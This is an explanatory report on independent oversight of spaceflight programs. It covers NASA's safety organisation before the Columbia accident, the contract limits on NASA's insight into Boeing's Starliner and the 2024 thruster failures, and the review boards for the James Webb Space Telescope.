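The Shuttle program bought safety services from the safety offices at NASA's centers and decided how much to buy, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the program they were supposed to question. Congressional auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it.

The lines of authority were also confused. At Johnson Space Center, one official represented the center, the program and NASA headquarters on Shuttle safety, and before each launch he helped to assess his own work. NASA's Office of Inspector General reviewed how the agency oversaw United Space Alliance's safety procedures. Its *Space Shuttle Program Management Safety Observations* (2001) reported that Johnson's safety office was not giving the program's safety manager the required support.

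Even with more money, the safety office would still have needed data and analysts. It could not do detailed analyses of its own, so its staff had to accept the engineers' results or argue against people who knew more. A safety contractor on the debris team agreed with the team's conclusions. Another asked whether the analysis was adequate, was told that it was, and did not pursue it.

Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, worked at headquarters, outside the Shuttle program. The previous autumn he had asked for an assessment of the danger from foam. When a colleague asked about getting images during the flight, he deferred to the Shuttle's managers. He had the managerial independence to disagree with them, but he had no independent analysis to support a different view.

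### Firing foam at a wing

In a test for the accident board on July 7, 2003, researchers fired foam from a gas gun at a wing panel, and the foam punched a hole about 16 inches across. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) described the test as strong support for the board's account of the accident.

The tests also showed that the panels could withstand much harder impacts than their specification required, according to Spaceflight Now's list of the board's findings. The specification required them to survive an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, because another requirement prohibited the tank from shedding debris. The foam weighed about 1.7 pounds, based on the board's estimate of its size. At 750 feet per second, it carried about 14,600 foot-pounds of energy, although a glancing blow would deliver only part of that to the wing. The panels therefore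 passed verification easily but failed validation, because real tanks did shed foam.

This test used estimates of the foam's size and speed from the launch film, but it did not rely on Crater or on anyone's opinion of how tough the panels were. The researchers had months to prepare it, and NASA probably could not have done the same during a 16-day flight. But foam had been hitting Shuttles since 1981, so NASA had had more than 20 years to try it. The board thought safety staff in a healthier organisation would have had the authority to order such tests.

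### The contract or the managers

The board's evidence supports the view that NASA managers' decisions were more to blame than contracting out. NASA had begun to accept foam strikes long before the 1996 contract. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. In 1983, foam came off the part of the tank that would later shed the piece that damaged Columbia's wing, the first known loss from that area. In 1992, NASA formally called such damage an accepted risk. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation for this pattern, the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the rules as normal.

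In October 2002, another large piece of foam broke off and hit one of the boosters. Classing it as an in-flight anomaly would have required NASA to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. The program gave it a lower classification and flew two more missions, the second of them Columbia's. Managers were trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a part of the International Space Station. During Columbia's flight, Ham wrote that the reasoning for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is". She was mainly concerned with what the foam strike meant for the next launch.

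The dispute over the danger was mostly between engineers and managers, with NASA and contractor staff on both sides. Boeing's engineers worked on the analysis through the weekend after managers had decided it could wait, and United Space Alliance staff asked for images. Some of United Space Alliance's senior managers, however, agreed with NASA's senior managers that images were unnecessary.

Contracting out left NASA without a team that could run its own analysis and challenge Boeing's. Managers could have compensated by asking for photographs, but they refused to. The board did not want NASA simply to replace those managers, because it thought the agency's budget, schedule and habits had shaped their choices and would shape their successors' too.

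### Technical authority and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center

The board wanted an independent technical authority to control the Shuttle's specifications and any waivers to them. A program manager who wanted to keep flying with a tank that broke the rule against shedding debris would then have to persuade engineers who were not responsible for the program's costs or schedule. The board also wanted a safety organisation with its own authority over safety work at every level.

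One model for this was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation. The board reported that 2.9 percent of the launches the corporation checked had failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The two groups also used different rockets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks.

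NASA gave technical authority to senior engineering and safety officials outside its programs. In 2003 it also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at Langley Research Center, to provide the technical second opinion that the safety office could not give that January. The center's specialists do their own tests and analyses.

A disagreement in 2006 showed both the value and the limits of the new arrangement. This time the head of safety, O'Connor, openly disagreed with the program. He and NASA's chief engineer recommended against launching the Shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a crew with a damaged Shuttle could take refuge on the space station. Discovery returned safely.

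The Shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew. It had lost two in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 68 percent. The later record is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked, especially since NASA had also changed the foam and begun inspecting the heat protection in orbit.

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's performance is hard to judge because its published studies mostly describe problems and don't measure how often its advice prevented one. Its *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* examined eight mishaps and found that weak technical controls and inadequate inspection were among the most common causes. The 2026 budget request would have cut the center along with the Fairmont facility. Neither reform has ended such failures. Investigators of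 the 2024 Starliner flight again criticised NASA's leadership, according to Klotz's *NASA Leadership Lapse Compromised Safety In Starliner Crew Flight Test*.

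## Access set by contract: NASA's view into Boeing's Starliner

NASA owned the Space Shuttle and could demand data from its contractors, even when it lacked the staff to analyse the data. Boeing owns Starliner, and NASA pays the company to fly astronauts to the International Space Station under a contract that determines how much of the capsule's design and testing NASA's engineers can examine. In June 2024, several of Starliner's thrusters failed during its first crewed flight. Investigators later concluded that NASA had put two astronauts aboard without knowing enough about the capsule to certify it.

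### What a fixed-price service contract buys

Under a traditional development contract, NASA specifies the spacecraft, pays the contractor's costs plus a fee and usually owns much of the result. If NASA's engineers want another test or a copy of the raw data, the agency pays for it and the contractor loses little by agreeing. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays any cost above the agreed price, so every extra test or report reduces its profit.

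A service contract narrows the buyer's rights further, because the company sells rides and keeps the vehicle. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the company also keeps most of the data. If NASA later wants something the contract doesn't list, it has to either persuade the company to share it or pay for a contract change.

NASA had good reasons to buy rides this way. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, it depended on Russia's Soyuz and paid as much as $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*, an overview by NASA's inspector general. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion, and both companies agreed to have vehicles ready by 2017. The fixed price protected NASA from much of the later cost growth. By 2025 Boeing's extra costs had passed $2 billion,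 according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). But a company losing that much money has a strong reason to resist tests that its customer can't require.

Some of the limits on NASA's engineers predated the 2014 contract. NASA had first funded the companies through Space Act Agreements, which are looser than ordinary government contracts. SpaceRef's *NASA IG Final Report*, on a 2013 audit, explains that each company defined its own requirements for passing its two main design reviews and then negotiated them with NASA. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes the 2026 investigation, which found that these agreements and NASA's own guidance prohibited its teams from giving feedback during key design phases. The teams also could not insist that a company resolve the comments they did submit, so they had little authority to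 change the design even where they had insight into it.

Boeing also helps build NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, under the older kind of contract. NASA officials said the agency owns much of that rocket's design and supervises its subcontractors more directly (SpaceQ, 2026). The difference in access therefore came more from the contract than from the company.

### A scale of access

What a checker can find depends on which of the developer's materials and people it can reach. The table starts with what developers share most readily:

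| Access to | What a checker can do with it | NASA's access to Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Learn what the developer has concluded | Briefings, which some staff regarded as lobbying |
| Documents | Compare the design with the requirements and look for missing hazards | Hazard reports, interface documents and software test plans |
| Source code | Find errors that the developer's tests don't trigger | Software audits, with more planned after the 2019 flight |
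| Raw test data | Recalculate results and find failures that a summary leaves out | A limited right to simulator data, which NASA did not use |
| Test equipment | Try conditions that the developer left out | Thruster tests at NASA's own site, after the failures in orbit |
| Subcontractors' records | Check parts that the main contractor did not make | Less direct supervision than on the Space Launch System |
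| Staff | Learn why engineers made a choice and what worries them | Plans to place NASA engineers with Boeing's software team after 2019 |

Checkers need the lower rows to test what they read in the upper ones. A summary can omit a warning that is in the documents, as Columbia's managers learned too late, and a document can contain a wrong number that a checker could catch only by using the flight data or the code. The lower rows are also harder to use, because raw data from a thruster test mean little to someone who doesn't know how the engineers set up the test. A checker with the data usually also needs the documents and some time with the staff.

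NASA's access to Starliner seems to have been best at the document level. It was patchy below that and improved mostly for software, after the first flight went wrong.

### Two software errors in 2019

Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. It copied the rocket's clock before the rocket had set the official launch time, which happens in the last part of the countdown. So after separating, the capsule acted as if it were at a different stage of the mission and failed to carry out the right manoeuvres. It fired its thrusters far too often, entered the wrong orbit and used so much propellant that it could not reach the station. Ten of its thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

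While the capsule was still in orbit, the clock error prompted engineers from Boeing and NASA to search other parts of the software for mistakes that could endanger the mission. After a few hours, they found a serious error that years of checks before launch had missed. It was in the sequence for separating the crew capsule from the service module, the section behind it that holds most of the thrusters. They corrected it before the capsule returned.

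A joint team from NASA and Boeing reviewed the two software errors and a separate problem with radio interference. In early 2020 NASA announced that the team had identified 61 corrective and preventive actions for the software errors, and Boeing accepted them all. Boeing was to strengthen its reviews and test the software across the whole mission, using simulators realistic enough to reveal faults. Investigators of the Milstar loss had found a similar weakness 20 years earlier.

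The joint team concentrated on Boeing's work, and NASA examined its own role separately. NASA promised to improve its independent verification of software and its insight into Boeing's programming. Its staff would work alongside Boeing's software team, participate more in the board that approved software changes, audit more of the flight software and test scripts, and recheck the evidence that the software controlled known hazards. NASA listed these improvements without explaining why its earlier checks had missed the two errors.

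NASA also planned to revisit hazards where the capsule's systems meet, but most of the new access was to software, and the next problems were in the hardware. In August 2021, 13 of the 24 oxidiser valves in the service module's propulsion system stuck closed during a countdown, which delayed the second uncrewed flight until May 2022. Starliner reached the station on that flight, but three more thrusters failed on the way.

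NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said the investigations of these flights had often stopped at the direct cause of a problem and fixed that, or had accepted the problem as unexplained. In some cases, he said, investigators had got even the direct cause wrong because they had not followed the data far enough. This suggests that part of NASA's trouble was how its engineers used the data they already had.

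### The thrusters and helium leaks in 2024

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on June 5, 2024, for a test flight of about eight days. As they approached the station, five of the service module's thrusters failed. This left the capsule unable to move forward and weakened its control over two of its three axes of rotation. It could not dock until controllers and the crew recovered four of the five thrusters. The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of NASA's 312-page investigation, reports that the investigators agreed with the decision to continue, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse.

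Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the software stopped using the thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers fell outside its limits. The thrusters had not physically broken. Frequent firing had heated the system, and some of the oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, turned to vapour before it reached the chambers. The heat also made Teflon seals inside the valves swell and block part of the flow. A design and manufacturing defect had already left those seals loosely held.

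The propulsion system uses helium to push propellant to the thrusters, and seven of its eight helium manifolds, or branching pipes, leaked during the mission. According to SpaceQ's list of the findings, the most probable cause was that the seals' material reacted badly with the oxidiser. The seals were also poorly sized. A long ground test with the actual chemicals might have revealed both faults.

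NASA tested thrusters at its White Sands site in New Mexico while the capsule was still docked, then decided to bring it back empty. During the return in September, one of the crew capsule's own thrusters failed too. That left only one thruster for that direction of control, and the investigators wrote that losing it would have killed any crew aboard. Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

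### Hardware outside its tested limits

Engineers qualify a spacecraft part by testing it in conditions at least as harsh as those it will meet in flight. Starliner's thrusters operated outside the range for which Boeing had qualified them. According to The Space Review, tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits. NASA accepted this risk for the 2024 flight without resolving the problem, and the investigators found that in doing so it had misjudged how serious the danger was.

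NASA can't blame the contract for all of this. Its managers knew the thrusters might overheat, and thrusters had failed on both earlier flights. Better data might have shown them how likely another failure was, but they could have refused to fly a crew until Boeing supplied it.

Another flaw had been in the design since early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. NASA required the propulsion system to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two failures, and the system could not do so. A checker could have found the flaw without raw data by comparing the design documents with the requirement, which is ordinary verification.

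### What the investigation blamed

NASA appointed the investigators in February 2025, after the program that managed Starliner had investigated itself. They finished in November, and NASA published their report on February 19, 2026. They interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, for the part on management. None of the three root causes they named was a technical fault.

The first was NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which gave the agency too little data and knowledge to accept a vehicle still in development as if it were a finished service. Isaacman likewise wrote in a letter to NASA's staff that the "limited-touch" approach had left the agency without the understanding it needed to certify a spacecraft to carry people, and that its managers had been inconsistent about when to watch Boeing's work and when to control it.

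The second cause was Boeing's poor systems engineering, the work of making separately designed parts function together. Boeing also relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, which left gaps in hardware testing. Some of the necessary tests did not exist, so neither Boeing's managers nor NASA's could fill those gaps by reading Boeing's summaries more carefully.

A third factor was that NASA wanted two companies able to carry crews. According to NASASpaceflight, witnesses described a common belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the program was within six months of a scheduled launch, so engineers had little time to pursue questions that might take a year to answer.

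During the flight, some staff felt that NASA was having to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Engineers had faced the same problem when they asked for photographs of Columbia's wing. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data, and some interviewees thought optimistic managers from both NASA and Boeing were lobbying when they presented it. Investigators also found that selective data sharing had increased mistrust between the two organisations. NASA engineers outside the Starliner program felt excluded from important decisions, so data that reached the agency did not necessarily reach the people best able to challenge it.

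The investigators made 61 recommendations, a different list from the joint team's 61 actions in 2020. They cover repairs to the thrusters and seals, the missing protection against failures during the return to Earth, and changes to NASA's organisation and culture. The lessons include testing hardware in conditions closer to those of a real mission and recording flight measurements more often. According to a June 2026 progress summary for the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the program was addressing the recommendations and had already changed its management and operations (Spaceflight Now, 2026).

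### The simulator data NASA did not use

On June 30, 2026, NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* summarised a second inquiry, an audit of both companies' contracts. NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training but did not exercise it before the crewed flight. The agency therefore never fully analysed failures that had occurred in the simulations.

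The auditors thought NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight and its use of parts that had flown before. NASA had also accepted launch schedules that the auditors considered unrealistic. A buyer who trusts the contractor and expects to launch soon has little reason to spend weeks on simulator records, even if the contract allows it.

*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) says the unused data would probably have helped NASA protect the crew. The data might not have revealed the thruster problem, though, because a simulator shows a valve seal swelling in the heat only if its programmers already know it can happen. They would have been more useful for finding weaknesses in software, procedures and training.

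The auditors made six recommendations, and NASA agreed to all of them. One was that NASA get access to the companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes. Another was that it give priority to hiring people with the skills the program needed most. The auditors warned that staff shortages could further weaken oversight and delay technical solutions. The additional test data would also be of little use without staff who had time to examine them.

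### Access denied, never bought or left unused

A checker can lack information because the contractor refuses to provide it, because the buyer never paid for the right to see it, or because nobody asks for it even though the buyer is entitled to it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and Starliner's history contains clear examples of only the last two.

NASA's contract for Starliner did not give it the close view of development that it has on the Space Launch System, and NASA gave up the right to comment on important parts of the early design. The best time for an agency to negotiate such access is before signing, while companies are still competing for the work. By the time Boeing's capsule failed its first test flight, NASA had spent years and billions of dollars on it and wanted a second way to reach the space station, so it was in a weak position to threaten to end the contract.

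The simulator data are the clearest case of access that NASA had but did not use. NASA's engineers needed time to study the data, and they needed managers who wanted to know what was in them. Stronger contract language would not have provided either. A program could set a date by which its checkers must either use each access right or record why they decided not to, much as NASA now requires a waiver for skipping independent verification.

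The investigators' finding about selective data sharing comes closest to showing that Boeing denied NASA access, but it does not establish that Boeing refused a specific request that NASA was entitled to make. If a contractor does refuse, the buyer needs a quick way to take the dispute to someone with authority over payments or the launch.

Starliner recorded some measurements too infrequently for engineers to diagnose faults easily, and broader data rights could not have supplied the missing measurements. Boeing plans to fit a flight recorder with a higher recording rate. Checkers who join a project early can ask for sensors and tests while there is still time to add them, which is another reason to include them in the design phase.

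### Boeing's response and the redactions

Boeing did not dispute the investigation's findings. It thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and changed its culture in the 18 months since the flight. It also said it remained committed to NASA's plan for two providers. Boeing did not take part in the news conference where Isaacman presented the findings, and its short statement did not address his criticism of the decisions behind the flight.

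The public can't check all of those findings. Isaacman said NASA had redacted the report only where the law required it or "as directed by our commercial partner". In its announcement, NASA put this more mildly, saying it had coordinated the redactions with Boeing to protect proprietary and private information. The Space Review found many details blacked out in the sections on the thrusters and helium leaks, along with most pictures of the spacecraft's systems, but fewer redactions in the sections on management. Readers therefore learned more about management problems, such as shouting in NASA's meetings, than about why the valves failed. NASA and Boeing explained more of the technical causes later that year.

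Boeing has changed the seals, added heat barriers and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and changed the software so the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered the thrusters' temperature by about 100°F. Boeing must also redesign the valve part that holds the seals before Starliner can carry people again. NASA now plans a cargo flight in January 2027 and a crewed flight in 2028. The upgrades and the approval of a new rocket for Starliner will cost NASA another $359 million, according to ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). That is about 9 percent of Boeing's original contract, so the fixed price has not protected NASA from every cost of the failure.

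### SpaceX under the same kind of contract

SpaceX had the same type of contract as Boeing and received $1.6 billion less. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule in 2020, three years late, and by September 2026 the company was about to launch its 14th crew for the agency. Zimmerman, who writes a blog that favours commercial spaceflight, concludes that Boeing was at fault and that NASA should stop buying from companies that do bad work. He also argues that close government supervision has a poor record, and NASA did own and supervise both Shuttles it lost.

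SpaceX's success shows that a company can build a safe capsule under a hands-off contract, but it is weaker evidence that NASA knew enough to tell a safe capsule from a dangerous one. NASA had also seen much more of SpaceX's work in operation, because an earlier Dragon had been carrying cargo to the station since 2012. Crew Dragon also had problems, including a capsule that exploded in a ground test in 2019.

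Zimmerman's advice also assumes that a buyer can tell in time which companies are good, and NASA misjudged Boeing. NASA could have learned from the two uncrewed flights that its confidence was misplaced, but it put a crew on the third flight without fully understanding why thrusters had failed on the first two.

Service contracts can cause disputes even when the contractor has a good record. SpaceX is also developing a lunar lander for NASA, and a 2026 audit found that NASA and SpaceX had not agreed on what manual control the crew must have. Turner (2026), in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*, argues that NASA's arrangement for supervising the lander is good at tracking milestones but gives the agency little power to settle such technical disagreements. When reporters asked Isaacman whether he worried about oversight of SpaceX, he said that NASA's scrutiny should depend on the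 danger of the mission, regardless of the contractor or how well its earlier flights went.

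## Periodic review boards: the James Webb Space Telescope

A standing review board examines a whole project, including its technology and budget, but normally only about six times before launch, whereas analysts at the Fairmont facility follow a project's software for years. The James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory that NASA launched in 2021, was managed by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with Northrop Grumman as the prime contractor. It had a standing review board throughout its construction. NASA also set up temporary panels in 2010 and 2018, after the telescope ran far over budget and schedule.

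### How a standing review board works

After the Columbia accident, NASA replaced the various reviews of each project with a single board, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025). Under NASA's handbook for the boards (2023), the head of the mission directorate and the director of the NASA center responsible for the project approve the chair and members, in consultation with the agency's chief engineer and chief financial officer. For the largest projects, NASA's associate administrator must approve them too. The chair must come from outside the center that runs the project, but the project manager helps draw up the list of other members and so has some say in who reviews the project.

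A board usually has 12 to 16 participants, who may come from NASA, other agencies, universities or industry. NASA's rules require officials to screen them for conflicts of interest. A core group is supposed to stay throughout the project's development, which can take more than a decade. The board meets to review the requirements, the mission definition, the preliminary design, the detailed design, the plans for assembling the system and the system's readiness to operate. It is normally inactive between these reviews.

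The project opens its cost and schedule records to the board 100 days before a review, and delivers updated versions 60 and 20 days before. The records include the master schedule, staffing plans, cost estimates and a list of known risks. At the review, the project's leaders brief the board and answer its questions. A member who sees a problem can file a request for action, which the project must answer. The board also rates the project green, yellow or red on six subjects, including its technical approach, its management, and its cost and schedule.

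Within 48 hours, the chair sends a one-page summary to the officials who appointed the board. The chair later briefs the councils of senior managers that advise on whether the project should enter its next phase. The project's managers hear the findings before NASA's leaders do. The board can examine the project's work but has no authority to direct it, so it can only recommend changes.

### What the 2010 panel found in the budget

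In June 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, where Goddard is based, asked NASA for an independent review of Webb's rising cost. John Casani of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory led the panel, which held 66 interviews, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) praised the engineering but found that the budget had been unworkable since July 2008, when NASA approved the project for full development. NASA's leaders had believed that Webb had a 70 percent chance of launching by June 2014 at a cost of nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that it had no chance of doing so. The project team had not added up the current cost of each task and had left known problems out of the budget.

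Some of the warning signs were visible in the budget figures. The project expected its costs to fall from $376 million in 2009 to $191 million in 2011, although spending on a spacecraft usually keeps rising after the preliminary design. NASA added a reserve of only 17 percent for 2009, below the 25 percent minimum in Goddard's rules. The reserve was more than 90 percent for each year from 2011 to 2013, but by then the project would already have had to postpone work.

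Webb's standing review board had examined this budget in 2008 and persuaded NASA to plan for a launch in June 2014 instead of June 2013. But the board recommended about $500 million less than an independent estimate NASA's cost analysts had prepared for it. Better access to data would not have solved this problem, because the board had a more realistic figure and chose not to rely on it.

When money ran short, the project put off work until the next year, which typically doubled or tripled the cost of that work. The project's reports rated it red on cost in seven of the nine quarters after its approval. NASA's leaders thought this meant the contractor, Northrop, was failing to control its costs, and added money a little at a time, although the overruns on the instruments and equipment that Goddard managed itself were about as large, in percentage terms, as Northrop's.

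Casani's panel estimated that Webb would cost about $6.5 billion and could launch in September 2015 at the earliest, if NASA added about $250 million in both 2011 and 2012. It recommended a budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough, a 25 percent reserve every year, and a stronger team of analysts at headquarters to test the project's figures. NASA agreed with the recommendations. It appointed a new senior manager for Webb at headquarters, according to SpaceNews, and planned to have the project's management report directly to the administrator's office, according to Spaceflight Now.

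In 2011 NASA set a new estimate of $8 billion for development alone, and it later planned to launch in October 2018. The panel had correctly identified what was wrong with the budget, but its own figures also proved too low. It had called them a minimum and had lacked the time to prepare a full independent estimate.

### Three mistakes at Northrop Grumman

In February 2018, GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018) warned that, given the amount of work left, the launch would probably slip again and the project might exceed its $8 billion limit. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Evaluating JWST Independent Review Report*, NASA announced another delay on March 27 and created a new review board the same day. Its chairman was Thomas Young, who had led Lockheed Martin's review of its own work after the Titan failures.

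Young's board had ten members and two months. Its report, which NASA (2018) published with the agency's replies, blamed part of the delay on simple mistakes by Northrop's staff:

| Mistake | What happened | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solvent | Workers cleaned the propulsion system's valves with a solvent that damaged them, without checking with the valves' manufacturer | A procedure requiring the manufacturer's approval, or a trial on a spare valve |
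| Wrong wiring | A technician misread an instruction and wired a test incorrectly, which sent too much voltage to the propulsion system's pressure sensors | An inspector looking at the wiring, or a voltage measurement before anyone connected it to flight hardware |
| Loose fasteners | Workers tightened the nuts on the sunshield's covers only until they were level with the ends of the bolts, so the nuts did not lock | A comparison with the fastener's specification, or a vibration test on a sample cover |

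Northrop had an inspector for the wiring, but the inspector took the technician's word that it was correct. The workers who fitted the nuts were trying to keep protruding bolts from snagging the sunshield's delicate membrane. The change removed that risk but created another, which a second engineer might have noticed on the drawing.

The fasteners were probably the most expensive of the three mistakes. AmericaSpace's *Complexity, Human Errors & Other Factors Delay Webb Telescope Launch Again* (2018) put the delay they caused at six months or more. The board's schedule analysis suggests about seven months. The fastener problem moved the date by which Webb had a 70 percent chance of being ready from August 1, 2020, to March 7, 2021. The project was spending $34.7 million a month, so a seven-month delay would cost about $243 million.

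The board gave no separate figures for the solvent and wiring mistakes, but described the costs and delays as substantial. Northrop had to remove the valves from the spacecraft, repair or replace them, and reinstall them. Repairs to the sensors also took longer because the first new welds were defective. The board expected the total launch delay, from October 2018 to March 2021, to cost about $1 billion.

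Young's board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Northrop to correct unclear procedures, let only trained and certified staff work on the telescope, and hold people responsible for what they approved. "A signature sign-off must mean something," the board wrote. It recommended that Goddard and Northrop search the finished hardware for other hidden mistakes. It also wanted the engineer responsible for each component to stay involved until the telescope was working in space, because that responsibility had ended after design and testing at Northrop.

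NASA accepted the intent of all the recommendations and set a new launch date of March 30, 2021. The total cost rose to $9.66 billion. Northrop paused work while independent reviewers rewrote all the propulsion procedures, using suggestions from the people who carried them out. The company also introduced a checklist to make sure its inspectors acted independently, and rewarded workers who stopped a task because something looked wrong. NASA began auditing how Northrop verified its installation of the telescope's flexible parts, including the sunshield.

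### Why briefings reveal little about workmanship

The faults that Casani's panel found were in the budget documents, so experienced readers could see them without visiting the factory. Workmanship errors rarely appear in a briefing because the people giving it don't know about them, and the schedule shows the task as finished. If an inspector signs off on wiring without looking at it, the record looks the same as it would after a proper inspection.

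Engineers found the loose fasteners, for example, after a test that used loud sound to simulate a launch. A July 2018 briefing dates the discovery to the first week of May (NASA, 2018), when Young's board of ten experts had been working for about a month and had not found the problem.

Young's board was better at explaining why the mistakes had happened, partly because it interviewed people at several levels of the project as well as hearing presentations. It promised not to quote interviewees by name, and it called the interviews invaluable. The GAO had also asked to interview 30 technical experts at Northrop while Webb was under construction, but the company insisted that a supervisor be present, according to SpaceNews' *Northrop Should Rethink Refusal To Allow GAO To Interview Project Staff*. Behind the Black's *GAO denied access to Webb telescope workers by Northrop Grumman* reported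 that Northrop was concerned the interviews would intimidate its employees, although a supervisor's presence might have intimidated them more.

GAO's *Case Study 25*, which covers 17 months of Webb's cost data, found some of the contractors' figures unreliable. Northrop and another contractor, Harris, were forecasting final costs below the lowest figure GAO considered realistic.

Young's board found that the monthly reviews described Webb's problems consistently, but that summaries for senior managers, at the quarterly reviews and above, could be read as playing them down. Some charts used yellow for a "minor issue", although yellow at NASA usually meant a problem that could compromise the project.

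People at the factory have a better chance of noticing poor workmanship. In 2010, Casani's panel noted that Goddard had no resident manager at Northrop, even though Northrop's contract made up nearly half of Webb's budget, and recommended sending at least one senior person. By 2018 Goddard was providing extra staff for the assembly work, and Young's board credited them with improving the written procedures and reducing mistakes.

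Government inspectors at a plant also need the contractor to act on what they find. NASA used the Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors for the Pentagon, to oversee Boeing's work on the Space Launch System in New Orleans. The agency's officials told NASA's auditors that Boeing had generally been unresponsive when asked to correct problems, SpaceNews reported. Government inspectors also cannot check everything, so for most tasks the government depends on the contractor's own inspectors. This is why the failure to inspect Webb's wiring was more worrying than the wiring mistake itself.

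### The successful launch as evidence

Webb launched on December 25, 2021, and unfolded its sunshield and mirrors over the next two weeks. Engineers could not fully test this sequence on Earth, and a failure at any of hundreds of points could have ended the mission.

Webb's success is only weak evidence that the late reviews helped. If Webb had an 80 percent chance of working without Young's board and a 90 percent chance with it, the board would have halved the risk of failure, but success would be only 1.125 times as likely with the board as without it (0.9 / 0.8). Northrop and NASA had also found the solvent, wiring and fastener problems before the board finished its report.

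The new procedures and the search for hidden mistakes may have prevented other failures. The board also told NASA to put mission success ahead of cost and schedule, which probably made it easier for engineers to take the time they needed.

The board calculated an 80 percent chance that Webb would be ready by March 23, 2021, but the telescope launched nine months later. The pandemic caused some of that delay. However, GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) reported in January 2020, before the pandemic disrupted the work, that a new analysis had found the project unlikely to launch by March 2021. The cost forecast was much more accurate. In May 2021, GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) put the total at about $9.7 billion, almost the same as NASA's 2018 figure.

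### Standing review boards in 2025 and 2026

In 2015 NASA closed the central office that ran the standing review boards and gave the work to the mission directorates, which are also responsible for the projects under review. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned in 2025 that this could let the directorates "grade their own homework". NASA had appointed a chief program management officer in 2022 to support the boards, but gave the position no budget of its own and no power to enforce the handbook.

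The auditors surveyed people who had served on the boards or managed projects under review. Of 132 who answered a question about access, 17 said that projects had denied or delayed information they needed, most often about money and schedules. Nearly half of those who answered another question said that missing or late information had made a review worse. Five of 23 chairs and 12 of 109 members had felt pressure to change their scores or recommendations, usually to soften the wording.

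Most respondents still thought the boards were useful. Of the 137 respondents, 100 said a board had identified a significant problem that the project had overlooked or played down. Many respondents were judging their own work, so this is not strong evidence. Some board members also complained that projects had closed requests for action too early because managers wrongly believed they had the problem under control. The auditors concluded that a project should not be able to close a technical request on its own.

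In February 2022 the standing review board for OSAM-1, a mission to refuel a satellite in orbit, called the schedule aggressive but concluded that the project had met all the criteria for its design review. Two months later NASA raised the cost from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion and delayed the launch, and in 2024 it ended the project. The board for Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, identified the schedule as the largest risk, but Psyche still missed its 2022 launch date because its navigation and control software was late.

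Mars Sample Return was a project to bring Martian rocks to Earth. In September 2022 its estimated cost was about $6 billion. A year later a temporary board put the cost at $8 billion to $11 billion and found that some of the main parts of the program had not received a thorough independent review. The board recommended separate standing review boards for three of them.

NASA called in temporary boards for all three missions, as it had for Webb. These boards usually arrive when a project is already in trouble, so they know where to look. Their findings suggest that waiting for the next scheduled review can hurt a project, but don't prove that temporary boards review better than standing ones. In the survey, 114 of 134 respondents thought more meetings between reviews would help. Others worried that frequent contact would burden the projects and make the reviewers less independent.

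The auditors made 12 recommendations. NASA accepted 11 and part of the other, but declined to give the chief program management officer a stronger oversight role. It promised a revised handbook by March 27, 2026, and training for new members by July 31. The auditors had also asked NASA to find and fix the causes of late data, and NASA promised more guidance in the handbook. But the handbook is only advisory, except for its rules on conflicts of interest, so a project that delivers its data late would not break any rule in it.

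## Technical reviews and tiger teams in the Defense Department

NASA uses standing review boards, but the Defense Department splits this kind of work among teams that assess a program's technical risks before major decisions, temporary panels that study programs in trouble, and a permanent office that judges whether weapons work in combat conditions. Only the permanent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has a legal power to hold up production.

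### Technical risk assessments

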